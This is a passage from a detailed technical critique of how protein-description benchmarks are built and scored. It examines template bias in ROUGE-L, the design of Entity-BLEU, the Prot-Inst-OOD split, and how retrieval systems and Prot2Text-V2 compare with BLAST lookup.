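One answer names the right domains but uses a different template from the reference. It begins "The sequence you provided has been analyzed for potential protein domains or motifs" and ends with "The results are: ABC transporter domains". Another answer copies the reference's template exactly but names GGDEF, MHYT and EAL domains, which are unrelated to ABC transporters. The table shows both scores, calculated by hand ignoring capitals and punctuation, and includes a third answer that stops at the end of the template.

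| Answer | Length in words | LCS with the 15-word reference | ROUGE-L | BLEU, unsmoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right domains, different template | 19 | 5 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Wrong domains, same template | 16 | 13 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| No domains, same template | 12 | 12 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

The right answer shares only the words "sequence", "the", "ABC", "transporter" and "domains" with the reference, in that order, so it scores 10/34. It has no run of four words in common with the reference, so its BLEU is zero. The wrong answer's precisions for runs of one, two, three and four words are 13/16, 11/15, 10/14 and 9/13.

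Wu and colleagues report 0.27 and 0.04 for the right answer and 0.83 and 0.73 for the wrong one. The small differences in ROUGE-L probably come from how their script splits text into words, and the 0.04 must come from smoothing.

The third row shows the worst failure, because an answer that names no domain scores higher than both of the others. An answer with the right domains in the reference's template would score 1.0. So on this item, getting the biology wrong lowers ROUGE-L by 0.16, while using a different template lowers it by 0.71.

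### How a model learns the template without reading the protein

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to make each word of the training answers more probable, given the prompt and the words before it. In the example, 12 of the 15 words belong to the template. A model can predict most of them from the question and the preceding words, so its training error can fall considerably before it learns anything about proteins.

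According to *QProtFuse*, the 51,187 catalytic-activity items in the training split of Prot-Inst-OOD, a benchmark rebuilt so that lookup fails, use only five distinct questions. Training therefore repeats each question about 10,000 times on average, with answers that reuse the same stock phrases.

On the domain task of this rebuilt set, fine-tuned BioT5+ has a ROUGE-L of 37.9 out of 100, which looks like partial success. Its Entity-BLEU, which counts only biological terms, is 0.1 out of 100. Stock phrasing could easily produce this gap between the two scores. In the example above, an answer with the wrong domain scores 0.84 if it uses the reference's template and 0.17 if it uses the other one. At those scores, a model that used the reference's template a third of the time and never named a correct domain would average 0.39, or 39 out of 100.

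The same thing happens without fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a few solved examples in its prompt, and it scored 38.7 on ROUGE-L and 0.1 on Entity-BLEU, much like BioT5+. Llama-3.3-70B, prompted the same way, scored 44.5 on ROUGE-L for catalytic activity, higher than all five fine-tuned models, but its Entity-BLEU was also 0.1. These models had presumably picked up the phrasing from the examples. *Unlocking Biological Workflows for Robust Protein-Text Question Answering* also tested Llama-3.3-70B with a few examples on the same domain task, and reported a ROUGE-L of 11.5, compared with the 36.8 that Wu and colleagues found. Entity-BLEU was close to zero both times, so the threefold difference in ROUGE-L came from something other than biological content, most likely the choice of examples.

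The later paper also fine-tuned Galactica on both the original and the rebuilt data. On the domain task, its Entity-BLEU fell from 69.6 with the original data to 4.6 with the rebuilt data, but its ROUGE-L fell only from 52.0 to 42.5. Someone who looked only at ROUGE-L would think the model had performed fairly well on unfamiliar proteins.

ROUGE-L can also fall when answers improve. In *QProtFuse*'s tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's Entity-BLEU rose from 0.8 to 35.4 when it received annotations from the retrieval system ProtQueSt, but its ROUGE-L fell from 26.0 to 21.2.

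### Counting only the biological terms

Wu and colleagues designed Entity-BLEU to remove the template from the score. A program picks out the biological terms in the answer and in the reference, keeps them in order, and computes BLEU on the two lists. In their main results they use single terms and pairs of adjacent terms with equal weight, so

Entity-BLEU = BP · √(p₁ · p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ now count terms and pairs of terms. The program recognises 11,341 terms, which Wu and colleagues collected from two annotation resources, InterPro and EC-GO, and from the metadata of Mol-Instructions. They removed vague words such as "domain". The answer with GGDEF, MHYT and EAL domains now scores zero, as it should.

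Papineni and colleagues had already tested a similar score alongside BLEU, counting only correctly translated names. It was harsh even on human translators, who matched the reference's names only about 80% of the time for Romance languages and about 60% for Arabic and Chinese. Exact matching penalises legitimate variants, which are common in biology.

To validate Entity-BLEU, Wu and colleagues compared it with two other scores on answers from their own retrieval system. Its correlation with entity F1, which measures the overlap between the two sets of terms, was 0.88 to 0.91 across four tasks. Its correlation with scores from a language-model judge was 0.67 to 0.79.

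This is weaker support than it looks. Entity F1 uses the same extracted terms as Entity-BLEU, so a fault in the term list would affect both scores and leave the correlation high. The judge extracts terms independently, but it is prompted to compute an F1 score from them, so it mainly tests the extraction. No biologist rated the answers. The validation also omits the fine-tuned models, for which switching from ROUGE-L to Entity-BLEU makes the most difference.

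A more basic fault is that BLEU depends on order. Wu and colleagues criticise ordinary text scores for mishandling unordered lists, but their own score counts adjacent pairs of terms. Suppose the correct answer really were GGDEF, MHYT and EAL. The table scores four answers individually, without smoothing and with each name counted as one term.

| Terms in the answer | Entity-BLEU | Entity F1 |
|---|---|---|
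| GGDEF, MHYT, EAL | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| EAL, MHYT, GGDEF | 0 | 1.00 |
| GGDEF, MHYT | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| GGDEF, EAL | 0 | 0.80 |

Reversing a perfect answer reduces its score to zero. Leaving out the last domain lowers the score by 0.39, but leaving out the middle one reduces it to zero, because "GGDEF, EAL" is not an adjacent pair in the reference. Pooling the counts over a test set, as *QProtFuse* does, prevents these zeros but still penalises differences in order. Pairs may not be worth including. In their translation tests, Papineni and colleagues found that single words best indicated whether a translation conveyed the content, while longer runs of words were a better guide to fluency.

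The term list causes another problem. Because part of it comes from the benchmark's own labels, the program is sure to recognise the reference's vocabulary but may miss other correct wordings. "Makes vitamin B2" might get no credit where the reference has "riboflavin biosynthetic process". This favours lookup and retrieval systems, which copy from records that use the listed terms.

Still, unlisted synonyms can't explain most of the near-zero scores. Without retrieval, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored an Entity-BLEU of 0.01 on the rebuilt domain task. A language-model judge, which could recognise synonyms, gave it only 0.96 out of 10 for recalling the reference's terms.

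Finally, Entity-BLEU does not measure how biologically close a wrong answer is to the right one. An answer that names a neighbouring enzyme in the same pathway can score as badly as one that names a muscle protein, unless it shares a listed term with the reference description.

### Other ways to score an answer

Comparing sets of terms solves the ordering problem. Entity F1 does this, and so does the measure in *ProtTeX-CC* (2025), which divides the number of shared keywords by the number of distinct keywords in the two texts combined. A language model extracts the keywords, so the score depends on that model rather than on a fixed list.

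Partial credit requires a record of how terms relate. The Gene Ontology (GO), a standard vocabulary of protein functions, arranges its terms from general to specific. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026) maps a model's descriptions to GO terms, adds every broader term that each one implies, and computes precision, recall and F1 on the expanded sets. If the reference is "protein serine/threonine kinase activity" and the answer is "protein kinase activity", the answer gets full precision and loses only some recall. However, broad terms are easy to get right, since any two enzymes share "catalytic activity". Enzyme answers could also get partial credit for how many of the four parts of the EC number are correct, counting from the left and stopping at the first error.

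Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko (2026), in *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation*, object that fixed vocabularies flatten or lose details such as the specific substrate or the direction of a regulatory effect. They instead have a GPT model grade answers using a rubric that allows partial credit. Before grading, they delete curators' tags such as "(By similarity)", which BioMedGPT-10B had learned to reproduce.

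However, a judge's scores depend on its rubric. The rubric in *QProtFuse* averages four marks, for recall, precision, specificity and plausibility. Qwen3-8B, answering catalytic-activity questions without retrieval, got 0.00 out of 10 for recall but 9.81 for specificity. Its overall mark was 4.98, which seems high for answers that were specific but wrong.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the wording problem because scoring only requires checking which option the model picked. *STELLA* (2025) measures how often a model picks the correct function from among decoys, alongside BLEU and ROUGE scores for its written descriptions. The result depends heavily on the decoys. If they come from unrelated families, the model only needs to recognise the protein's family, and a lookup program could do just as well by choosing the option closest to its retrieved annotation. Decoys from the same family would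 make a much better test.

Having experts read the answers is still the most direct check. For *Protein as a Second Language for LLMs*, five people with at least two years of biological research experience rated each answer from 0 to 5. This is practical for a sample but hardly for the 14,503 items of Prot-Inst-OOD. A reasonable compromise would be to score the whole test using set-based F1 with GO's broader terms and have experts read a few hundred answers.

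### What the template does to the lookup comparison

An answer that lookup copies from the training set comes with its template, so part of lookup's ROUGE-L is also credit for phrasing. This could inflate its score, but it probably doesn't explain why it beats the models on Mol-Instructions. Suppose that a task uses several templates, that template j appears in a fraction qⱼ of the answers, and that the choice has nothing to do with the protein. Then

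P(copied answer has the reference's template) = Σ qⱼ²

P(most common template is the reference's) = max qⱼ

A model that always writes the most common template matches the reference's template at least as often as lookup does. If one template accounts for 40% of the answers and six others for 10% each, the model matches 40% of the time and lookup 22%. A model can also choose a template to suit the question, whereas lookup doesn't use the question at all. On templated tasks, any template bias in ROUGE-L should therefore favour the fine-tuned models, and when the scores tie, lookup's answers may be better on content.

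On the rebuilt domain task, an extreme case, BioT5+ scores 37.9 on ROUGE-L against 16.3 for MMseqs2 lookup, but 0.1 on Entity-BLEU against lookup's 2.0. Both methods do badly on this task, and which one ranks higher depends on the score. The drop in lookup's scores after Wu and colleagues merged the tasks into one pool is similarly ambiguous, because a record retrieved from the wrong task loses ROUGE-L points for its template as well as its content.

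On UniProtQA and the captioning sets, text-overlap scores may instead favour lookup, because many of the reference answers are sentences written by curators, which lookup can copy word for word.

The fine-tuned models may have learned more than phrasing. On the original Mol-Instructions split, the Galactica model from the later paper has Entity-BLEU scores between 49.3 and 69.6, so it names many of the right terms. Its ROUGE-L on the function task is 55.2, which makes it almost certain that the 7.1 in Wu and colleagues' table came from a failed run. But the later paper didn't score plain lookup, and Wu and colleagues' main comparison on that split uses only ROUGE-L. Scoring both the fine-tuned models and lookup there with entity F1 would require only the saved answers.

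## Prot-Inst-OOD, a test set rebuilt so that lookup fails

In their paper at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, Wu and colleagues also built a new test set by redistributing the proteins of Mol-Instructions so that copying the closest training protein's answer should no longer work. Later papers call it Prot-Inst-OOD. "OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning that the test data differ systematically from the training data.

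### Clustering, dividing and moving proteins back

Wu and colleagues built Prot-Inst-OOD by re-splitting the 299,029 training and test items of the four Mol-Instructions tasks, so it has no new proteins or questions.

To build Prot-Inst-OOD, the researchers first grouped all the sequences into clusters with MMseqs2. They set no minimum identity or alignment length and kept the very loose E-value limit of 100,000 that they had used for lookup, so even a weak resemblance could put two proteins in the same cluster. They then randomly assigned 80% of the clusters to training and 20% to test. This cluster split should prevent close relatives from being divided between the two sets.

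They then used MMseqs2 to find the closest training protein to each test protein. If the two had the same label, they moved the test protein into the training set. They repeated this step twice to catch proteins whose closest training relative had changed because of earlier moves.

The final test set has 14,503 items: 5,487 on function, 4,297 on description, 2,732 on domains and 1,987 on catalytic activity. This is 4.9% of the data, whereas a random fifth of the clusters should contain about a fifth of the items, or roughly 60,000. The moves therefore probably removed about three-quarters of the original test items, or fewer if a few giant clusters happened to land in training. The cluster split had apparently done little to stop lookup, since for most test proteins the closest training protein still had the right answer.

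One likely reason is the clustering mode. In the mode Wu and colleagues chose, MMseqs2 picks a representative protein and groups it with proteins that align to it directly. Two relatives that align to different representatives fall into different clusters, so one can end up in the training set and the other in the test set by chance.

### The scores, and two versions of the lookup row

Wu and colleagues compared lookup and fine-tuned models with their own retrieval system, RAPM (Retrieval-Augmented Protein Modeling). RAPM ranks stored records by a similarity score that gives equal weight to sequence similarity and to the similarity of ESM-2 vectors:

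s = 0.5 · sim_seq + 0.5 · sim_emb

When several proteins share an annotation, RAPM also stores the average of their vectors, so a query can match the group's average as well as a single protein. RAPM then puts the best-matching records and a few solved examples into the prompt of a general-purpose language model. To make the comparison with the fine-tuned models fair, Wu and colleagues let RAPM retrieve only from the training set.

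The table gives Entity-BLEU, which counts only biological terms, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Function | Description | Domain | Catalytic activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, MMseqs2 | 11.9 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| BioT5+, fine-tuned | 3.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| BioGPT, fine-tuned | 6.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Galactica, fine-tuned | 14.4 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 16.2 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
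| Llama-3.3-70B, solved examples only | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, solved examples only | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1, solved examples only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with RAPM | 41.5 | 16.9 | 7.3 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with RAPM | 35.3 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 16.3 |
| GPT-4.1 with RAPM | 46.6 | 20.9 | 32.0 | 38.9 |

On these figures, lookup does about as badly as the fine-tuned models, and Llama-3.2-1B beats lookup on three of the four tasks. The general-purpose models name almost no correct terms without retrieved records. With records, GPT-4.1 scores highest on every task.

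However, Wu and colleagues published two different sets of scores for lookup. The scores above come from the main table of the latest version of their paper. In the other set, which still appears elsewhere in that version, MMseqs2 scores 45.2 on function, 16.5 on description, 12.7 on domains and 12.6 on catalytic activity. By those figures, lookup still beats every fine-tuned model in the table on every task, by a factor of nearly three or more. Its average of 21.8 would also be close to that of Llama-3.3-70B with RAPM (22.3), so only GPT-4.1 would gain much from RAPM.

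The two rows most likely come from different searches. Wu and colleagues say that the four tasks are trained and tested together in the latest version, so the lower scores probably come from searching all the training items in one pool. A pooled search often returns an answer to the wrong question, which cut lookup's average ROUGE-L nearly in half on the original benchmark. Lookup's ROUGE-L on the domain task supports this explanation, at 16.3 in the lower row and 43.4 in the higher one. Any answer copied from another domain question includes a stock sentence about domains, which is enough for a ROUGE-L of around 40 even if the domain is wrong. With a score of only 16.3, many of the copied answers were probably about something else.

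If so, the lower row reflects both the new split and a handicap unrelated to proteins that a filter on question type would remove. The higher row is then the better measure of homology transfer on this set. By that measure, transfer is much weaker than on the original benchmark, but it hasn't failed.

### Selecting against one method

Whichever row is right, the low lookup scores can't be held against lookup, because Wu and colleagues chose the test items by running lookup and removing those it got right. Suppose that lookup answers a fraction a of the items correctly, and that a model is right with probability p on those items and q on the rest. Then

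model's accuracy before filtering = a · p + (1 − a) · q

model's accuracy after filtering = q

Lookup has p = 1 and q = 0 by definition, so perfect filtering would reduce its accuracy from a to zero, however useful it was before. A model that made as many mistakes as lookup, but on different proteins, would keep some of its score and appear more accurate. Ranking lookup against other methods on this set is therefore close to meaningless. A fairer comparison would use the data as they stood after the cluster split, before lookup was used to decide which items stayed.

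The filtered score is still useful as an estimate of q. It measures whether a model has learned anything beyond what the closest training protein's label supplies, for which the scatter plot on the original benchmark gave only weak evidence. The estimate is rough because Wu and colleagues also retrained the models on different data.

The filter didn't remove every item that homology transfer can solve. *QProtFuse* measures how often a search of the training set finds a record with exactly the right annotation, after discarding records that answer a different kind of question. MMseqs2's top hit is right for 5.5% of the test items, and one of its top ten hits is right for 19.0%. Searching with ESM-2 vectors averaged over all layers raises these figures to 9.3% and 24.6%. A search that matches proteins directly to annotation texts finds the right text in its top ten for 29.2% of the items.

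In their main text, Wu and colleagues describe the filter as removing test items whose answers are in the training set, but in their appendix they describe checking only the closest training protein. Given these figures, they must have used the second version, because the first would have left no correct annotations to find in the training set.

Prot-Inst-OOD was filtered with MMseqs2, so it is also biased against MMseqs2 in particular. Lookup with MMseqs2 and ESM-2 performed almost equally well on the original benchmark, but on this set ESM-2 ranks the right annotation first 70% more often than MMseqs2. Some of that gap may come from a real advantage on distant relatives or from averaging the layers, but some must come from the filtering.

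### How close the remaining test proteins are to training

Moving test proteins into training may also have undone part of the cluster split. This is an inference from the published procedure; Wu and colleagues don't discuss it. For example, a test cluster might contain three related enzymes, A, B and C. If the closest training protein to A has the same label as A, A moves to training. B and C, which have a slightly different label, stay in the test set. Their closest training protein is now probably A, which is perhaps 80% identical to them. Because their label differs from A's, the next round of filtering leaves them in the test set, with a close relative in training.

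The only available measurement fits this account. *Unlocking Biological Workflows for Robust Protein-Text Question Answering*, published in May 2026, reports an average identity of 59.95% between test and training sequences for Prot-Inst-OOD, compared with 71.31% for Mol-Instructions. That is lower, but still far above the twilight zone, yet the paper describes the test proteins as sharing "minimal sequence homology" with the training data.

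The paper doesn't report how long the alignments were. By Rost's formula, 60% identity is good evidence of shared structure only if the alignment covers more than about 27 residues. With no minimum length and a very loose E-value limit, a search can return short chance matches with high identity, which would inflate the average. A table of identity and alignment length would show how many test proteins have a close relative in the training set.

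If most of the matches are real, the test set consists largely of exceptions to homology transfer. Even in the stricter estimate cited by Punta and Ofran, 30% of enzyme pairs at 50% identity share the full EC number. In this test set, the closest training protein has the same annotation in 5.5% of cases. The filter kept proteins whose close relatives have different labels and proteins with no close relatives.

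Some of these exceptions may be of little biological interest. Two labels can differ because one enzyme has evolved a new function, but also because a curator added a detail to one record. In an example from the May 2026 paper, the reference answer for an enzyme that helps to build long fatty acids ends with "H(+) + NADPH", while the records of its relatives end with "NADPH + H(+)", although the reaction is the same. An exact string comparison would count lookup's answer as wrong and keep the item. An expert could estimate how common this is by reading a few hundred test items next to their closest training records.

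Doing well on proteins with no detectable relative takes a different ability from doing well on proteins with a close but misleading relative. A single average can't separate the two, so it would help to know the score for each kind of protein in the set.

### Which fine-tuned models lose their scores

The 2026 paper fine-tuned the same models separately on Mol-Instructions and on the rebuilt data. Galactica's Entity-BLEU on catalytic activity fell from 67.7 with Mol-Instructions to 1.4 with the rebuilt data, and on description it fell from 55.8 to 0.8. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 60.8 to 0.5 on catalytic activity and from 49.2 to 0.4 on description.

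In the formula above, q is close to zero for these models, so almost all of their success on Mol-Instructions came on the kind of item that lookup also gets right. This is much stronger evidence for the sceptical view than a tie in average scores, and it's hard to reconcile with any real ability to work out an enzyme's reaction from its residues. It doesn't prove that the models copy from one particular relative, because a model that recognised whole families would also do badly on proteins whose labels differ from those of their relatives.

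Protein2Text, with its ESM-2 encoder, is an exception to what the paper calls a "total failure" of fine-tuned models. It scores 26.2 on function, 9.3 on description, 22.2 on domains and 11.0 on catalytic activity. These scores may be too low. Two columns are probably swapped in this row, the only one where the score based on runs of up to four terms is higher than the score based on runs of up to two. Swapping them back would give 38.7, 22.7, 30.4 and 17.8. The model scored 45.1, 27.6, 40.7 and 32.2 on Mol-Instructions, so it lost far less than Galactica did.

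This result may be flawed. If the later team started from the connecting parts that Protein2Text's developers had already trained on UniProt descriptions, the model's training may have included some of the test proteins paired with their descriptions.

*QProtFuse* reports a similar exception in Prot2Text-V2, another model that connects a protein encoder to a language model. The QProtFuse team fine-tuned it on the training half of the rebuilt set. Without retrieving any records, the model scored 42.4 on function, 16.8 on description, 26.3 on domains and 26.7 on catalytic activity. Its average of 28.1 is higher than those of two general-purpose models with RAPM in the same table, Qwen3-8B (22.4) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (20.7). The team trained it for up to 24 epochs, while Wu and colleagues trained their models for two.

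The collapse of fine-tuned models on this set has been shown only for certain models, mostly ones that read amino-acid letters as ordinary text and were trained briefly. Nobody has yet separated the effect of using a protein encoder from that of training longer. Fine-tuning Galactica for 24 epochs, or Prot2Text-V2 for two, would help to do so.

Prot2Text-V2 can't have reached its score just by repeating the label of the closest training protein, because that label is almost always wrong here. It could still be combining the labels of several relatives, since the right label is often among those of the ten closest. Both the model and lookup also get partial credit when a relative's label shares some terms with the reference. Wu and colleagues give two rows of lookup scores. Lookup averages 21.8 in the higher row, only about six points behind Prot2Text-V2, and 5.1 in the lower row, more than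 20 points behind. Until this discrepancy is resolved, it is unclear whether fine-tuning adds much on this set. Wu and colleagues could resolve it by releasing the lookup answers.

### What happens when the search covers all of Swiss-Prot

The 2026 paper's own system, 2D-ProteinRAG, runs BLAST against all of Swiss-Prot, not just the benchmark's training set, and takes the three best matches. It splits their records into fields such as function, catalytic activity and location in the cell, and a small classifier keeps the fields relevant to the question. A second filter groups the remaining texts by meaning and keeps the group that includes text from the closest relative. A language model then writes the answer.

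For the fatty-acid enzyme mentioned above, BLAST returned long records on pathways, membranes and several reactions. The filters kept only one reaction, which was worded identically in two relatives' records. The language model copied it into a sentence.

The table compares Entity-BLEU on the two versions of the benchmark. Gemini-3-Flash is a general-purpose model from Google.

| Method | Records it can use | Catalytic activity, original set | Catalytic activity, rebuilt set | Description, original set | Description, rebuilt set |
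|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, fine-tuned | None | 67.7 | 1.4 | 55.8 | 0.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, solved examples only | None | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash with RAPM | Training set | 62.8 | 19.2 | 51.0 | 9.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash with plain BLAST | Swiss-Prot | 64.0 | 65.6 | 53.7 | 35.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash with 2D-ProteinRAG | Swiss-Prot | 73.8 | 70.6 | 59.8 | 36.5 |

With plain BLAST, Gemini-3-Flash does as well on catalytic activity in the rebuilt set as in the original. The new split makes the task very hard for a system that can use only the training set, but no harder for one that can search Swiss-Prot.

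This is to be expected from how the test set was built. The cluster split keeps relatives together, so many of a test protein's relatives are also test proteins, and their records are in Swiss-Prot. Swiss-Prot also contains the near-copies that Fang and colleagues removed when they built Mol-Instructions. 2D-ProteinRAG excludes a retrieved protein only if it matches the query at every position along its whole length, so it allows a relative that differs by one residue.

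On the description task, plain BLAST's score still falls from 53.7 to 35.3. The filter may explain this too, because it favoured proteins whose relatives have different labels. For these proteins, a larger database will often supply more relatives with the wrong description.

To test how much scores depend on close relatives, the 2D-ProteinRAG paper removed database entries more than 80%, 60% or 40% identical to the query, using Llama-3.1-8B as the model. At the 40% cap, plain BLAST scored 0.02 on catalytic activity and 2D-ProteinRAG scored 3.48. The paper describes the second result as resilience because it is still above fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B's score. But 2D-ProteinRAG scores around 70 without a cap, so it lost about 95% of its score.

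The fall of plain BLAST to near zero may partly reflect the limits of Llama-3.1-8B. Even without a cap, the model scored only 14.6 with plain BLAST because it handled long unfiltered records poorly, while Gemini-3-Flash scored 65.6 with the same kind of input. Some relatives below 40% identity have the same function, and a stronger model might have made better use of them. Repeating the caps with Gemini-3-Flash would show how much of the fall is due to the small model rather than to a lack of useful information in distant relatives.

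Whether a protein is "out of distribution" therefore depends on the data a system can use. A fine-tuned model that works alone has only its training data, so it is right to report the protein's distance from the training set. For a system that searches Swiss-Prot when it answers, the relevant distance is to the closest protein in Swiss-Prot, and by that measure most of this test set is probably not out of distribution.

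In *ProtAgent*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with eight billion parameters to use bioinformatics tools and tested it on a different set of 1,000 questions, also labelled OOD. They checked that no test protein had a detectable relative among the 780 training proteins at 30% identity over 80% of its length, which is an easy condition to meet with so few training proteins. They are unusually clear that the label does not imply that a protein or its annotation is missing from the tools' databases.

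Their model succeeded on 61.0% of the questions, about the same as GPT-5.5 with the same tools (60.8%). Some of the reference answers came from SignalP 5.0, a program that predicts whether a protein carries a signal for export from the cell, and the model could call SignalP 6.0. On those questions, the test measures whether the model can choose the right tool and report its output, a useful skill that has little to do with reading a sequence.

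### What a retrieval-augmented score measures

Most later work on Prot-Inst-OOD has tried to retrieve better records. *ProtQueSt* (2026) takes the question into account when retrieving them, because a protein that catalyses the same reaction as an enzyme may have different domains. It combines a search for proteins with similar structural features and a search for matching annotation texts, which first adjusts the protein's vector to suit the question. It reports an Entity-BLEU of 48.79, 37% higher than RAPM's.

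That figure depends on the language model as well as the retrieval method. *QProtFuse* rebuilt ProtQueSt from its published description, without access to the code. The rebuilt version scored 35.4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 26.7 with Qwen3-8B. It may differ from the original, but the 8.7-point gap between the two language models comes from differences in how they handle the retrieved records.

A more capable model doesn't always score higher. With QProtFuse's own retrieved records, Qwen3-8B scored 32.3 on Entity-BLEU and the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 28.7. The smaller model probably did better because it stayed closer to the wording of the records, which raises Entity-BLEU, rather than because it understood proteins better. A language-model judge rated DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers higher, at 6.68 out of 10 against 6.22.

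The 2D-ProteinRAG paper tests which parts of its system matter. With Llama-3.1-8B on catalytic activity, plain BLAST scored 12.1 on a version of Entity-BLEU that counts runs of up to four terms. Adding only the filter that matches fields to the question raised this to 65.4. The filter's classifier receives only the question and the field names, not the protein or the contents of the fields, so the part responsible for nearly all of the improvement can't have learned anything about proteins. It identifies what the question is about, and failure to do this had also hurt lookup in a merged pool.

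The filter that compares relatives with each other added only 1.1 points on this task, but it raised the score on function from 10.6 to 23.9. Deciding which relatives to trust is closer to what a biologist does, although the filter uses a simple rule that always favours the closest one.

Using both filters raised Gemini-3-Flash's scores by 5.0 points on catalytic activity and 0.2 on domains, so the model could apparently find the relevant field in a long record without them. This is a real contribution from the language model, but the skill involved is reading English.

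Wu and colleagues found something similar when they removed parts of RAPM. On 256 function questions, GPT-4.1 scored 56.2 with the full system, 50.0 without the sequence search, and 46.7 without the solved examples in the prompt. Removing the examples lowered the score more than removing the search, even though the examples describe other proteins and mainly teach the model what an answer should look like.

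All of these systems need the sequence to search with, but it is BLAST, MMseqs2 or ESM-2 that compares it with other proteins. GPT-4.1, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-3-Flash score around zero or one when they have the sequence and no records, so nearly all of their score with retrieval must depend on the records. A high retrieval-augmented score on Prot-Inst-OOD is therefore evidence that the database contains informative relatives and that the system uses their annotations well. That may be all that matters to a laboratory with a new protein, since it can search Swiss-Prot too.

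The language model may still use the sequence once it has the records, for instance to choose between two relatives with conflicting records. An easy test would be to keep the retrieved records but replace the sequence in the prompt with that of an unrelated protein. If the score hardly changed, the model was using only the records.

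## Whether trained models beat alignment on distantly related proteins

Prot2Text-V2 did better on Prot-Inst-OOD than most models that don't use retrieved records, so it may have learned something that lookup can't supply. Fei, Chatziannastasis and colleagues (*Prot2Text-V2*, 2025) tested this more directly by comparing the model with BLAST on proteins at different distances from its training data.

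### Prot2Text-V2 and its distance from the training data

The model's encoder is ESM2-3B, a version of ESM-2 with three billion parameters. A two-layer projector connects it to Llama-3.1-8B, which writes the description.

Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers average the residue vectors of a protein into one vector x and the word vectors of its description into another, y. They then minimise

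loss = −log [ exp(x · y / τ) / Σ exp(x · yᵢ / τ) ]

where the sum runs over all the descriptions in a batch of 1,024 and τ is 0.07. The loss is small when a protein's vector is closer to its own description than to the other 1,023. (They also apply it, with less weight, to the standard deviations of the vectors.) In the second stage they fine-tune Llama to write the descriptions.

The first stage therefore trains the model in retrieval, and it raised BLEU-4 on the test set from 39.0 to 43.3. The encoder matters more, since a variant that gave Llama the amino-acid letters as ordinary text scored only 21.4. This suggests that the encoder, not just longer training, explains why Prot2Text-V2 held up on Prot-Inst-OOD when most fine-tuned models collapsed.

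The data come from Prot2Text, the model's 2024 predecessor, which combined sequence with predicted structure and generated text with the much older GPT-2. The dataset contains about 257,000 Swiss-Prot proteins, which the clustering program CD-HIT grouped at 40% sequence identity, the lowest threshold it supports for proteins. There are 248,312 proteins for training, 4,172 for validation and 4,203 for testing, and the split is meant to keep every test protein below 40% identity to the training set. The baseline uses BLAST to search the training set with each test protein and returns the description of the highest-scoring match.

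A 40% identity cap leaves a lot of room for homology transfer, because many homologs are less than 40% identical and Swiss-Prot often describes a whole family in the same words. Prot2Text-V2's answers match the reference word for word 39.2% of the time. No one could deduce a curator's exact wording from a sequence, so the model must have learned most of those sentences from training proteins.

Fei and colleagues also report scores by similarity to the closest training protein. They label the similarity bands as percentages, but the numbers are BLAST bit scores, which depend on alignment length as well as identity. The second column below converts them into E-values for a 300-residue protein and a training set of about 87 million residues, estimated from the average length of Swiss-Prot entries. The other columns give BLEU-4.

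| Best match in bits | E-value at the top of the band | Prot2Text | ProtT3 | Prot2Text-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 24 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 11.9 |
| 30–35 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 5.3 | 15.2 |
| 35–40 | 0.02 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 14.8 |
| 40–45 | 0.0007 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 14.0 |
| 45–50 | 0.00002 | 12.6 | 13.1 | 16.1 |
| 50–55 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 16.0 | 10.9 | 22.2 |
| 55–60 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 20.8 | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| 60–65 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 21.7 | 31.0 | 29.3 |
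| 65–70 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 27.0 | 40.8 | 31.1 |

The BLAST scores appear only as a curve. Prot2Text-V2 is ahead of BLAST up to 50 bits, and BLAST is ahead above 55.

The lead below 35 bits is not very impressive, because matches that weak are mostly chance and BLAST is copying the description of a more or less random protein. A model that had learned which descriptions are common would beat it without using the sequence. Scoring the most common description, or the model's answers without a sequence, would show how much of the 12 to 15 points comes from guessing common descriptions.

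The model's lead at BLAST scores between 40 and 50 bits is better evidence, because BLAST usually finds a true relative in that range and the model still gives a better description than the relative's. The model may be combining information from several distant relatives, or identifying the family from features that pairwise alignment misses.

Even so, the model's score depends heavily on how closely a test protein matches the training data. It stays around 15 for matches of 30 to 50 bits, then doubles by 70 bits. Its BLEU-4 on the whole test set is 43.3, higher than in any band in the table, so a large share of the test proteins, probably more than half, must have matches above 70 bits. Even an alignment with just under 40% identity over 300 residues typically scores well over 100 bits. The main results table has no row for BLAST, but if BLAST's lead above 55 bits continues beyond 70, BLAST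 could well have the higher score on the whole test set.

One sample answer concerns a distant protein, ATOX1_BACCR from the bacterium *Bacillus cereus*, which protects its cell against a toxin called BC_0920. The model correctly described a protein that neutralises a toxin of this type, but it named the toxin BC_0922 and added details about competition in biofilms that are not in the reference. A label like BC_0922 is a gene's serial number in one genome, so it can't be inferred from the protective protein's sequence. The model most likely took the label from the record of a related protein, which would be homology transfer, with the kind of mistake that method makes, at a distance where BLAST struggles.

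Two biologists also rated descriptions of nine well-known proteins from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. BLAST averaged 3.22. The paper reports an average of 3.61 for Prot2Text-V2, but the individual ratings it lists average 3.17, the same as for the original Prot2Text. With only nine proteins, the difference between 3.22 and 3.17 is too small to rank BLAST above either model.

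### Enzyme classification, where wording doesn't matter

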